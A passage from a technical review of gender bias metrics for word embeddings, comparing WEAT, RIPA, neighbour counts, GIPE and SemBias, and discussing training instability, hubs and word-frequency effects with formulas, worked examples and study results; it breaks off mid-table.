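A longer list of gendered word pairs would help, but the definition would still leave out indirect bias. It compares the entry for "nurse" and "man" with the entry for "nurse" and "woman", but sets no condition on the entry for "nurse" and "receptionist". A corpus with as many female engineers as male ones would have had a different count for "handsome" and "engineer". Subtracting the gender direction makes the entries for "he" and "she" equal, but there is no reason to expect it to produce that corrected count. Theorists still define bias through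 pairs. *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025) calls a word biased if it is more strongly related to one member of a pair than to the other, and removes the bias by equalising the two distances. By that definition, "nurse" could be free of bias even if all its neighbours were female-leaning.

### Single neighbours and aggregate patterns

If gender accounts for only part of the clustering, it is hard to say what a good score would be. George and colleagues point out that nobody knows how far apart stereotyped words should be, because one can often guess a word's stereotype from its meaning. Other caring jobs also lean female, so a male share of 50% among the neighbours of "nurse" would require choosing neighbours for their gender over their meaning.

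They therefore consider indirect stereotypes undesirable only in aggregate. "Carpenter" may be closer to "strong" than to "emotional" simply because carpenters lift heavy things. A pattern across many jobs and adjectives is harder to explain without gender. So they compared ten occupations held mostly by women and ten held mostly by men with two lists of adjectives, one stereotypically feminine (such as "sentimental" and "fussy") and one stereotypically masculine (such as "courageous" and "boastful").

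Across ten training runs of GloVe on web text, the median effect size was 1.14. Swapping gendered words in the corpus reduced it to 1.03. George and colleagues' method, which corrects the co-occurrence counts before training, as in the "handsome engineer" calculation, reduced it to 0.81. The ranges over the ten runs overlapped, from 0.93 to 1.26 for the original vectors and from 0.66 to 1.02 for the corrected ones.

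Averaging over many words removes accidents, such as an odd association of one job, but it does not remove a difference in meaning that runs through a whole list. The male occupations include plumber, mechanic, carpenter and machinist, and the masculine adjectives include "strong", "tough" and "forceful". Physical work could link several of these words, so even the aggregate score may partly reflect ordinary meaning rather than bias.

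## Why neighbour lists and global measures can disagree

An average over many words can show a gender difference that is too small to affect any neighbour list. Conversely, some debiasing methods bring every word's gender score to zero but leave the stereotyped neighbours in place. Both outcomes follow from how the measures work, so conflicting results for an embedding do not imply a mistake.

### WEAT and RIPA

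In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the word embedding association test, or WEAT. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair up concepts, on the theory that people are faster when they already associate the two. WEAT uses cosine similarities in place of reaction times. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as eight words for mathematics and eight for the arts, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female terms. The association of a single word w is

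s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

The test statistic adds these up for each target set and takes the difference:

S = Σ s(x) − Σ s(y).

The effect size compares the averages and divides by the standard deviation of s over all the target words together:

d = (mean of s(x) − mean of s(y)) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y).

The effect size runs from −2 to 2. The permutation test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way (12,870 ways for sixteen words), and computes the test statistic S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger S than the original split.

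Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. The effect size was 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words, 1.06 for mathematics and arts with male and female terms, and 1.24 for science and arts. They warned against comparing these effect sizes with those from studies of people, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2019, the relational inner product association, or RIPA:

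RIPA(w) = w · g,

where g is the gender direction, scaled to length one. This is the projection bias without the division by the length of w, so its value can be anything from −|w| to |w|. The length matters because it gives the score a meaning in terms of the corpus. Suppose a single pair, x and y, defines the gender direction. Under the conditions of their proof about debiasing, w · (x − y) is 1/λ times the difference between the table entries for w with x and for w with y. In skip-gram each entry is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts, minus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

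RIPA(w) = log[p(w | x) / p(w | y)] / (λ |x − y|),

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. So RIPA can be computed from an embedding and, separately, from the counts in its corpus.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured gender association in both Wikipedia text and the skip-gram vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average size of the association was 0.125 in the corpus and 0.119 in the embedding, so training did not increase it. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The score for "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order co-occurrence, which also determines which words are a word's neighbours. Projections and neighbour counts therefore have a common cause and usually agree on the direction of bias. But the two measures are still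 far from interchangeable, and Zhang and colleagues measured an agreement of only 0.48 between them.

### A difference that no list shows

A neighbour list keeps only the top of a ranking. In a vocabulary of 322,636 words, a list of 100 leaves out 99.97% of them. WEAT uses the cosines between the chosen words wherever they fall in the ranking, and adds up small differences between those cosines.

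Suppose that eight occupations have an average cosine of 0.22 with male words and 0.20 with female words, and that eight other occupations have the reverse. Suppose also that each occupation's 100th neighbour has a cosine of 0.45, and that no gender word comes close to making any of the sixteen lists. Averages of 0.20 and 0.22 are unremarkable. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of 0.19 in the GloVe vectors they examined.

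WEAT gives a very different impression. The associations average +0.02 in the first group and −0.02 in the second. If they vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.005, then

d = 0.04 / √(0.02² + 0.005²) = 0.04 / 0.0206 = 1.94,

which is almost the maximum. The two groups do not overlap, so no other split gives a larger S and the p-value is zero.

Both results are correct. The occupations do differ systematically, but gender words are not among their close neighbours, so somebody who only read the lists would miss the difference. A neighbour share could still reveal it, because it labels each neighbour by its lean and counts even a lean of 0.02.

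The example also shows that an effect size is not a measure of how large a bias is. If D is the difference between the group averages and σ the standard deviation within each group, then

d = D / √(D²/4 + σ²).

Multiplying D and σ by the same number changes nothing. Here are four cases:

| Average association of the two groups | Standard deviation within each group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 and −0.02 | 0.005 | 1.94 |
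| +0.002 and −0.002 | 0.0005 | 1.94 |
| +0.02 and −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.41 |
| +0.10 and −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The groups in the last row are fifty times as far apart as those in the second row, but their effect size is less than half as large. A debiasing method that shrank every association by 90% would leave the effect size unchanged, and a reader who saw only the effect size would conclude that the method had failed. The numerator of d, which papers seldom print, would fall by 90%.

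### Stereotyped neighbours with no projection

Four invented occupations illustrate the reverse case. The first number in each vector is the component along the gender direction, where positive means male. The second represents another difference between texts about women and texts about men, such as more mentions of family in texts about women and more mentions of sport in texts about men. The third represents work.

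| Word | Vector | Cosine with "nurse" | Vector without gender direction | New cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−2, 3, 6) | 1.00 | (0, 3, 6) | 1.00 |
| hairdresser | (−6, 3, 2) | 0.67 | (0, 3, 2) | 0.87 |
| engineer | (2, −3, 6) | 0.47 | (0, −3, 6) | 0.60 |
| mechanic | (6, −3, 2) | −0.18 | (0, −3, 2) | 0.12 |

After debiasing, every RIPA score and every projection bias is zero. The neighbours of "nurse" are still "hairdresser", "engineer" and "mechanic", in that order, and "engineer" is still closest to "mechanic". The two pairs stay together because of the second number, which does not affect any measure based only on the first.

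WEAT's result depends on which words represent gender. If they are "man" and "woman" after equalising, each occupation is equally close to both, so every association is zero and the effect size is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If first names represent gender instead, and "Amy" is (0, 6, 2) and "Paul" is (0, −6, 2) after debiasing, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.71 with "Amy" and −0.14 with "Paul". The effect size for the two female-leaning and two male-leaning occupations is then 1.9. So a global measure can agree with the neighbour list if its gender words differ along a direction other than the one debiasing removed.

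### Association tests with names

Gonen and Goldberg used names for this reason in 2019. Debiasing deals well with words like "girl" and "brother", so they replaced these with eight female names, such as Amy and Lisa, and eight male ones, such as Paul and Kevin. They then repeated the three gender tests of Caliskan and colleagues on the debiased vectors and got these p-values:

| Test with names | Hard debiasing, word2vec | GN-GloVe |
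|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

All six p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.000077 corresponds to one split out of the 12,870, so the career and family words were still almost perfectly sorted by gender. The p-values do not show how much debiasing weakened the associations, because Gonen and Goldberg reported none for the original vectors, and a p-value measures strength no better than an effect size does.

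Wang and colleagues published effect sizes for the same kind of test before and after debiasing. Here they are beside the clustering results for the 1,000 most biased words, where 50% is chance:

| Embedding | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts | Clusters that match gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.57 | 99.3% |
| After hard debiasing | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.83 | 74.3% |
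| After Double-Hard Debias | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.68 | 52.3% |
| GloVe | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 100% |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 100% |
| After hard debiasing | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 62.1% |
| After Double-Hard Debias | 1.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 55.5% |

A global measure can detect bias when a test of similarity between words does not, as the third row shows. After Double-Hard Debias, which uses the clustering test for tuning, the most biased words in word2vec no longer formed male and female clusters, yet two of the three WEAT effect sizes were above 1.5 and highly significant. This result is a counterexample to the idea, for which people often cite Gonen and Goldberg, that global measures are more lenient than tests of similarity between words.

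GN-GloVe raised the effect size for mathematics and arts from a non-significant 0.55 to a significant 1.21. Wang and colleagues warn that debiasing may amplify bias. The increase could also come from the effect size's denominator, or from comparing two separately trained embeddings on sixteen words. Some of the small scores appear to be missing a minus sign. The score of 0.16 for science and arts has a one-sided p-value of 0.62, and a p-value well above 0.5 normally indicates a negative association. If the score should be negative, hard debiasing slightly reversed the stereotype in GloVe.

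### Changing one score without the other

James and Alvarez-Melis provide the clearest evidence that the two kinds of measure can come apart, because they trained vectors to improve on each separately. They began with fastText vectors for 22,000 words and adjusted them with a one-layer neural network, whose starting weights were the vectors themselves. The first training target concerns pairs of gender-specific words. For a target word t, the aim is to make t equally probable near either word of each pair (a, b), so the loss is

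Σ [p(t | a) − p(t | b)].

The second concerns neighbours. The program finds the stereotypically male words closest to t and the same number of stereotypically female ones, orders each group by distance, and matches them up, nearest with nearest. With mᵢ and fᵢ for the i-th word in each group, the loss is

Σ [p(t | mᵢ) − p(t | fᵢ)].

As printed, neither formula has an absolute value, so a strong female association would count as better than a balanced one. The program presumably used the absolute differences.

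The comparison method, geometric debiasing, removes the gender direction. The neighbourhood score is 0.5 minus the average share of male-stereotyped words among a word's closest stereotyped neighbours, so a score of zero means an even split on average.

| Treatment | RIPA, average size | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.895 | 0.323 |
| Geometric debiasing | 0.096 | 0.328 |
| Balancing gender pairs | 0.320 | 0.250 |
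| Balancing neighbours | 1.705 | 0.083 |
| Balancing both | 0.372 | 0.034 |

Geometric debiasing cut RIPA by 97% but did not make the neighbours more balanced. Balancing the neighbours cut the neighbourhood score by 74% but left more than half of the RIPA score. The most male-leaning words in these vectors include "nfl", "halfback" and "sgt", and the most female-leaning include "pageant", "pregnancy" and "fertility". The measures may disagree because a word can be as close to "halfback" as to "pageant" and still be closer to "he" than to "she".

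Each treatment alone did little for the score it did not target. The combined treatment produced an embedding that scored well on both, though its RIPA score was somewhat worse than when only the gender pairs were balanced. James and Alvarez-Melis stopped training if results on standard tests of word meaning fell significantly, so the vectors should still be usable. But they balanced every word on their list, including "actress", "nun" and "dad", for which a low score is a defect.

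### GIPE and SemBias

Kumar and colleagues scored five embeddings with GIPE and SemBias. GIPE is their weighted average of the proportion of neighbours that are close because of gender. SemBias, a test that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published with GN-GloVe in 2018, uses only the direction from "she" to "he". Each of its 440 questions has four word pairs: one that differs in gender by definition, such as "headmaster" and "headmistress", one stereotyped pair, such as "manager" and "secretary", and two unrelated to gender. The embedding's answer is the pair whose difference vector is most nearly parallel to "he" minus "she".

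| Embedding | GIPE, threshold 3% | Stereotyped pair chosen | Gender-specific pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.115 | 10.9% | 80.2% |
| Hard debiasing | 0.069 | 6.4% | 84.1% |
| GP-GloVe | 0.145 | 8.0% | 84.3% |
| GN-GloVe | 0.142 | 1.4% | 97.7% |
| RAN-Debias | 0.040 | 1.1% | 92.8% |

GN-GloVe scores among the best on SemBias, but on GIPE both it and GP-GloVe score worse than GloVe with no debiasing. This also holds at thresholds of 5% and 7%.

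The way SemBias works partly explains the disagreement. Each question selects only the word pair most nearly parallel to "he" and "she", so the stereotyped pair is no longer selected once the gender-specific pair is more nearly parallel. GN-GloVe's training makes gender-specific pairs more nearly parallel by pushing male and female words apart. The score can therefore improve even if the vectors for "manager" and "secretary" don't change.

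GP-GloVe's improvement from 10.9% to 8.0% is weaker than it looks, because a change in a single stereotyped pair could account for it. The 440 questions combine 20 stereotyped pairs with 22 gender-specific ones, so each stereotyped pair appears in 22 questions. The improvement amounts to about 13 questions.

The poor GIPE scores also call for caution. GIPE always computes β, the share of a similarity that is due to gender, from the original vectors. Any word that enters a neighbour list had a lower original cosine with the target word than the word it displaced, and β rises as that cosine falls. Two words with gender components of 0.15 have a β of 1.5% if their original cosine was 0.60 and 3.5% if it was 0.40. Only the second pair exceeds the 3% threshold, although gender is equally strong in both. Retraining an embedding changes many neighbours for reasons unrelated to gender, and this alone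 could raise its GIPE. Training ordinary GloVe a second time and scoring it against the first run would test this. Without that comparison, the rise from 0.115 to 0.142, or about three neighbours in a hundred, is weak evidence that GN-GloVe made matters worse, and it is safer to conclude that GN-GloVe did not make them much better.

GIPE also depends on which words go into the average. Kumar and colleagues computed it for the words their own dictionary method selects for debiasing, and separately for those that hard debiasing selects. RAN-Debias scored best in every comparison except the one with the second set of words and a threshold of 7%, where it scored 0.011 and hard debiasing scored 0.007.

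### The choice of words

The three gender tests in WEAT use at most 24 names and gender terms on each side and a few dozen target words. The career set, for example, consists of "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career". Neither "nurse" nor "receptionist" appears in any of the sets. If WEAT scores fall after debiasing but the list for "nurse" stays the same, the two results are about different words, so they may not conflict.

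Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the choice of attribute words can reverse a measured association. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. When each target set has only one word, with associations s₁ and s₂, the standard deviation is |s₁ − s₂| / 2, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. The p-value is either 0 or 0.5 because two words can only be split in two ways.

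Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their example of the door and the curtain is weak support for this, because nobody runs the test on single words in practice, and with eight words in each set neither the effect size nor the p-value is fixed in advance. Their other argument applies to sets of any size. WEAT uses cosines, which divide by the length of each vector, and longer vectors tend to belong to more frequent words. In the invented example from the first section, the debiased vector for "nurse" has a dot product of 27 with both "man" and "woman". Both of those vectors have a length of 15, so both cosines are 0.27. If "man" had a length of 18 and the same dot product, its cosine would be 0.22. "Nurse" would then appear to lean female by 0.05, although the corpus that the vectors imply is balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that this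 makes little difference for pairs like "man" and "woman" that are about equally common.

In the English Wikipedia of April 2021, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained skip-gram and GloVe on this corpus and computed s for 222,144 words, with eight female and eight male terms as attributes. Frequent words leaned male in both embeddings, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. To test whether this came from the content of the articles, they shuffled all the words in the corpus five times and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling removes stereotypes because it makes the words that appear together random. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effect sizes for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more.

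WEAT is partly protected against this because it subtracts one target set's score from the other's, so any lean the two sets share cancels out. The protection fails if the words in one set are much more common than those in the other. Neighbour counts are also vulnerable, because their labels come from the same sort of difference between "he" and "she". A rare word in GloVe may be labelled "female" only because it is rare.

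Valentini and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use vectors, the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near female terms than near male ones. This measure didn't clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. But it counts only first-order co-occurrence, so phrases like "male nurse" could distort its results.

### Cancellation within a set

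WEAT can also underestimate bias. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) proves that the effect size, d, can be zero when every word in the test is biased. Suppose X contains "engineer" and "receptionist", with associations of +0.10 and −0.10, and Y contains "mechanic" and "nurse", with the same two values. Both sets have an average association of zero, so d is zero.

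Researchers do not always know in advance how strongly a word leans towards male or female. Schröder and colleagues give an example with vectors from BERT. The effect size was 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". When they replaced "sociologist" with "nurse", which should have increased the contrast, the effect size fell to −0.09. A score near zero requires the two sets to have nearly equal averages, so "nurse" must have leaned further towards male than "sociologist" did in these vectors. Schröder and colleagues present the result as a failure of the measure to register more extreme stereotypes, but the effect size was accurate about the averages, and the words did not lean the way their stereotypes would suggest.

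A more practical weakness is that WEAT ignores any lean that all the target words share. Adding 0.10 to every association changes neither S nor d. In an embedding where every occupation leans male, including "nurse", WEAT would detect only that some lean further than others. Schröder and colleagues call the shared lean "skew" and the differences between groups "stereotype", terms they take from earlier work on language models. They conclude that a high effect size is good evidence of bias and that a low one means little. The 2024 paper *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* makes the same point more formally.

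The 2024 paper shows that a single word's association s is zero only when the word is equally close to both sets of gender words, but that its largest value depends on which gender words are chosen. The effect size always has the same range, but it can be zero even when the words are biased.

Schröder and colleagues' own measure, SAME, averages the absolute size of each word's lean, so opposite leans cannot cancel. DirectBias does this too, but SAME takes its gender direction from the difference between the average male and average female vectors, whereas DirectBias and RIPA use a principal component. This choice could matter if, for example, two base pairs have the differences (2, 4) and (2, −4). The first number is the same in both, while the second has opposite signs. The principal component still lies along the second number, because 4 is larger than 2. A word with the vector (1, 0) is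 therefore closer to the same gender in both pairs but gets a DirectBias of 0. A word with the vector (0, 1) leans in opposite directions on the two pairs but gets the maximum of 1. Schröder and colleagues describe this as an extreme case. Real base pairs are much more consistent, though far from perfectly so.

SAME would not have settled the dispute over neighbours, because it also measures each word against a single direction, so all four invented occupations would score zero after debiasing. Schröder and colleagues do not regard this as a fault. They argue that Gonen and Goldberg define bias differently, and that the surviving clusters may reflect kinds of occupation that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes.

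### Comparisons from 2026

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) computed the principal components of the differences within gender pairs for GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. They then removed the components, first cumulatively and then one at a time, and tracked several scores.

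Removing the first component reduced direct bias to almost zero, and removing more made no further difference. This result is almost true by definition if the first component also serves as the gender direction. The WEAT score, by contrast, fell slowly and unevenly as more components were removed, sometimes rising again, and the pattern differed between embeddings. No single component had much effect on it. So the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many directions, much like the similarities between stereotyped neighbours.

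Ono and colleagues asked whether the shape of the vector space distorts WEAT. In many embeddings the vectors crowd towards one side, so that even unrelated words have positive cosines. A uniform increase would cancel when WEAT subtracts one average from another, but the crowding may affect some words more than others. Their remedy, whitening, subtracts the average vector μ from each vector x and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

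z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the dimensions vary together. They applied ten WEAT tests to seven models, two of them static embeddings, before and after whitening. In 22 of the 70 cases, a significant result became insignificant or the reverse.

Whitening hardly changed the link between names and career or family words in the static embeddings. The effect size went from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe. But in word2vec, the tests of mathematics and science against the arts were no longer significant. Ono and colleagues regard the whitened results as more reliable. This is plausible for GloVe, where whitening also brought the cosines closer to people's ratings of similarity on all three benchmarks. For word2vec, it improved one benchmark and slightly worsened the other two, so there is little reason to prefer the whitened results.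 Whitening changes every cosine, so it would also reorder neighbour lists, but Ono and colleagues tested only WEAT.

Kresin and colleagues measured the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that stay on its list after debiasing. This share declined as they removed more components. They interpreted the decline as damage to the embedding's meaning, whereas Gonen and Goldberg interpreted stable neighbours as a sign of surviving bias. The overlap score does not distinguish damage from improvement, because losing "housekeeper" from the list for "nurse" lowers the score by the same amount as losing "midwife".

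## How reliable neighbour lists and neighbour counts are

Neighbour lists can change without any debiasing. If a researcher trains word2vec twice on the same text with the same settings, the two runs may produce different lists for "nurse". A neighbour that disappears after debiasing might therefore also have disappeared in a second training run without debiasing.

### Why retraining changes a list

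Chance enters the training of word2vec in several places. The program starts from random vectors, draws its noise words at random and skips many occurrences of common words at random. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, gives the probability of skipping an occurrence as

1 − √(t / f),

where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is typically 0.00001. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, "she" accounts for 3.5 million of 1.7 billion words. At that setting the program would skip about 93% of its occurrences on each pass, and a second run would skip different ones.

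The order of the documents also affects word2vec's vectors, because word2vec adjusts them while processing the text. GloVe counts the whole corpus first, so the order doesn't affect its vectors, but they still start from random values. An older method, PPMI, builds a table of co-occurrence scores and compresses it with a standard matrix decomposition. It has no random step, so it gives the same vectors every time.

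Fixing the random numbers in advance can make word2vec repeatable. Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, call this "faux reliability" because it only replaces a random distortion with a fixed one. Downloaded embeddings have the same problem. Everyone who uses the Google News vectors gets the same list for "nurse", but that list comes from one of many possible training runs.

Two runs also tend to produce embeddings that are rotated relative to each other, so the numbers in the two vectors for "nurse" look unrelated. The rotation doesn't affect neighbour lists, because rotating a whole embedding leaves every cosine unchanged. The lists change because words move relative to one another.

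### How much lists change

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. With more than two embeddings, they average over all pairs. Their example is "international" in three word2vec embeddings of arts articles from the *New York Times*. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists of neighbours. The pairs of lists shared three, four and five words, so its stability was 40%.

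They then measured the stability of 2,521 words in word2vec, GloVe and PPMI embeddings, with five vector sizes between 50 and 800. The texts were five sections of the *New York Times*, the five combined, and the proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained each word2vec and GloVe embedding five times and used a regression to predict stability from properties of the word, the texts and the algorithms.

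When both embeddings came from the same kind of text, GloVe was the most stable, PPMI was close behind and word2vec was well below both. Embeddings of different kinds of text shared far fewer neighbours. Stability also varied by part of speech, averaging 47% for numerals and 30% for nouns. These averages probably include comparisons between different texts and programs, so stability should be higher when the same program is retrained on the same text.

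The effects of text order and word frequency are less clear. The features with the largest weights in the regression measured how early a word first appears in the training text, and Wendlandt and colleagues conclude that the order of the text is important. But leaving those features out only reduced the variance explained from 30.1% to 29.1%. Word frequency alone explained less than 1%, though this may understate its role, because the regression only covered words that occur in all seven sets of texts, which excludes the rarest. In a separate test of word2vec, rare words were the least stable, and words of medium frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable.

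The corpora were also small, from about 370,000 words to 61 million. Hellrich and Hahn used larger ones, taken from Google Books, to see whether historians could rely on neighbour lists. They trained three identical word2vec models on each set of texts and counted how often all three agreed on a word's single nearest neighbour:

| Texts | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
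| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 11% | 33% | 40% |
| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 36% | 54% | 57% |
| German, 1900–1904 | 20% | 47% | 54% |
| German, 2005–2009 | 31% | 50% | 53% |

Agreement among three models is a strict test, and some of the disagreements are trivial. The nearest neighbour of "mouse" in the older English texts was "mice", "rat" or "cat", depending on the run. But for "romantic", a common word, it was "lazzaroni" (the poor of Naples), "fanciful" or "melancholies". A historian with only one of these models could easily base an argument on a neighbour that appeared by chance.

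Hellrich and Hahn also compared the cosines with people's ratings of word similarity, a standard test of embedding quality, and found negligible differences in score among the three models. So embeddings can be equally good on average and still give different neighbours for a particular word.

### Which documents are in the corpus

Retraining on the same text is the mildest test because it doesn't vary the text, which is usually only a sample. Antoniak and Mimno point out in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018) that social scientists read neighbour lists as evidence about the people who wrote the texts. Lists used this way should not depend on whether the collection happens to include a particular article.

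They compared three ways of retraining. In the first, the documents stayed in the same order, so any change came from the program. In the second, they shuffled the documents. In the third, called the bootstrap, they drew documents at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they had as many as the corpus contains. Some documents then appear several times, and on average about 37% are left out.

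The corpora were *New York Times* articles on sport and on music, rulings from two American appeals courts, and posts from two Reddit forums. In some cases, the top-ten lists for the same word from two bootstrap samples shared no neighbours. The lists varied more when the corpus was small and when the documents were long. Some words, such as a defendant's name in a court ruling, are frequent in one long document and absent elsewhere, so a sample that leaves out that document loses all of the word's contexts.

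### Counts are steadier than lists

A neighbour count can stay the same while the list changes. If "librarian" replaces "receptionist" among the neighbours of "nurse", the number of female-leaning neighbours doesn't change, because both words lean female.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested how consistent bias scores are, using word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums. They trained each embedding 32 times with different random numbers. For every word they computed the projection, RIPA (the version of the projection that keeps the word's length) and the gender balance of the 100 nearest neighbours, each with 23 base pairs. Most words had acceptable consistency on all three measures, and the choice of measure explained only 0.4% of the differences in consistency. Rare words were less consistent. In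 one word2vec embedding of Wikipedia, 0.01% of 10,000 common words had poor consistency, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary.

This is reassuring, but the statistic only compares each word's variation between training runs with its variation between base pairs. A word therefore scores well if its base pairs give very different results and those differences are the same in every run. The statistic does not measure how many neighbours out of 100 change their label from one run to the next.

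### A baseline for debiasing

A change of rank after debiasing means little unless it is larger than the change between two ordinary training runs. Neighbours with similar cosines swap places easily. If a word's 20th to 60th neighbours have cosines that fall evenly from 0.50 to 0.45, a random change of 0.02 in one of them moves that neighbour by about 16 places.

The problem is worst for methods that retrain the embedding. In the ranks Kumar and colleagues published for "nurse", "housekeeper" moved one place under GN-GloVe and "girlfriend" fell 28, and both changes could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for "woman", which fell 212 places.

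With hard debiasing, the lists before and after come from the same training run, so every difference between them is an effect of the method. It is uncertain whether another run would produce the same neighbours before debiasing, and whether they would fall as far down the list afterwards.

Of the debiasing studies described so far, the one by George and colleagues comes closest to providing a baseline, because it reports ranges over ten training runs. But those ranges are for association scores of word sets and do not show how much neighbour lists vary. Kumar and colleagues' tables are the most detailed evidence on individual neighbours, but they give one rank per method. Du and colleagues did not include any debiased embeddings.

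### Hubs

Some words are on far more neighbour lists than others, although the average word must be on ten lists if every word in the vocabulary has a list of ten. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, define hubs as items that appear unusually often among the neighbours of others, and antihubs as items that never do.

Hubs arise from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with random points. In three dimensions, some pairs of points are close together and others are far apart. In 300 dimensions, most distances were around 25, and none of the 10,000 measured was below 20. When all points are about equally far apart, a point slightly nearer to the centre than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, although it is not close to any of them.

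Something similar happens with cosines if the vectors crowd towards one side of the space. Scale every vector to length one, and let m be the average of them all. A word x then has an average cosine with the whole vocabulary of exactly

x · m.

In the Google News vectors, random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.13. This equals the squared length of m, the mean of the normalised word vectors, so m has a length of about 0.36. A word at right angles to m has an average cosine of zero with the vocabulary, while a word with a cosine of 0.8 to m has an average of 0.29 and is therefore more likely to appear in other words' neighbour lists.

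The same few hubs can decide the neighbour counts of many targets. If "receptionist" were a hub, it would add a female-leaning neighbour to hundreds of lists, including those of words unrelated to offices. Feldbauer and colleagues warn more generally that hubs can spread their labels too widely. One-way neighbours, such as "nurse" on the list for "sweetheart" but not the reverse, are to be expected around a hub, though they also occur without one.

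Not all hubs are errors. Nielsen and colleagues examined five language models and found that certain words, such as "the" and "and", were among the ten most likely continuations of a very large number of sentences. These hubs were sensible guesses. On one set of texts, 39% of the hubs predicted by Pythia, one of the models, were correct, compared with 28% of its other predictions. But when the researchers used ordinary distance measures to find neighbours among the models' stored vectors, they found harmful hubs. A neighbour list from a static embedding is much closer to this second case.

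### Word frequency

Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words lean male even in shuffled text, but they measured this with association scores, not neighbour lists. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, a companion paper by Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), is more directly relevant to neighbour lists because it examined cosine similarity itself.

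Researchers grouped the words of the English Wikipedia by frequency and computed the average cosine of 500 random word pairs for each combination of groups. In word2vec, GloVe and fastText, pairs of frequent words had the highest similarity. GloVe also gave fairly high similarities to pairs of words with about the same frequency and low similarities to pairs with very different frequencies. When the researchers shuffled the corpus and retrained the embeddings, similarity still depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

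Since a neighbour list ranks words by cosine, GloVe probably favours neighbours that are about as common as the target word. It is unknown how strong this effect is at the top of a list. Random pairs have low cosines, and the similarity between "nurse" and "midwife" presumably comes much more from shared contexts than from word frequency.

The "he" and "she" labels in a neighbour count also depend on word frequency. In another experiment, the researchers deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word's occurrences fell from nearly 12 million to 10,000. The remaining sentences were still typical, so the gender scores should have stayed roughly the same. But in fastText, words of every frequency leaned female on average. A count using these labels would include hardly any male-leaning neighbours for any word. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" leaned further female than "hostess", and "lioness"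 leaned male.

That experiment created an extreme imbalance. In the real Wikipedia, "he" is about 3.4 times as common as "she", and after the deletions it was over 300 times rarer. A moderate imbalance should do less damage but may still flip the labels of words that lean only slightly towards one gender. Double-Hard Debias addresses the effect of frequency by removing a direction linked to it, but only after the embeddings are trained.

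### Base pairs, word forms and known gender

All the measures also depend on which two words stand for gender. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Google News vectors with ten base pairs and 320 professions. They compared the projection, the WEAT association score, RIPA and the neighbour count. The projection and the WEAT score are identical with a single base pair, so there are three sets of results.

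They treated each version of a measure as a judge that calls a word male or female, and used kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) to measure how well the judges agreed. In the table, the first row compares all ten base pairs with one another, and the other rows are averages over the ten pairs:

| Comparison | Projection | RIPA | Neighbour count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten base pairs with one another | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
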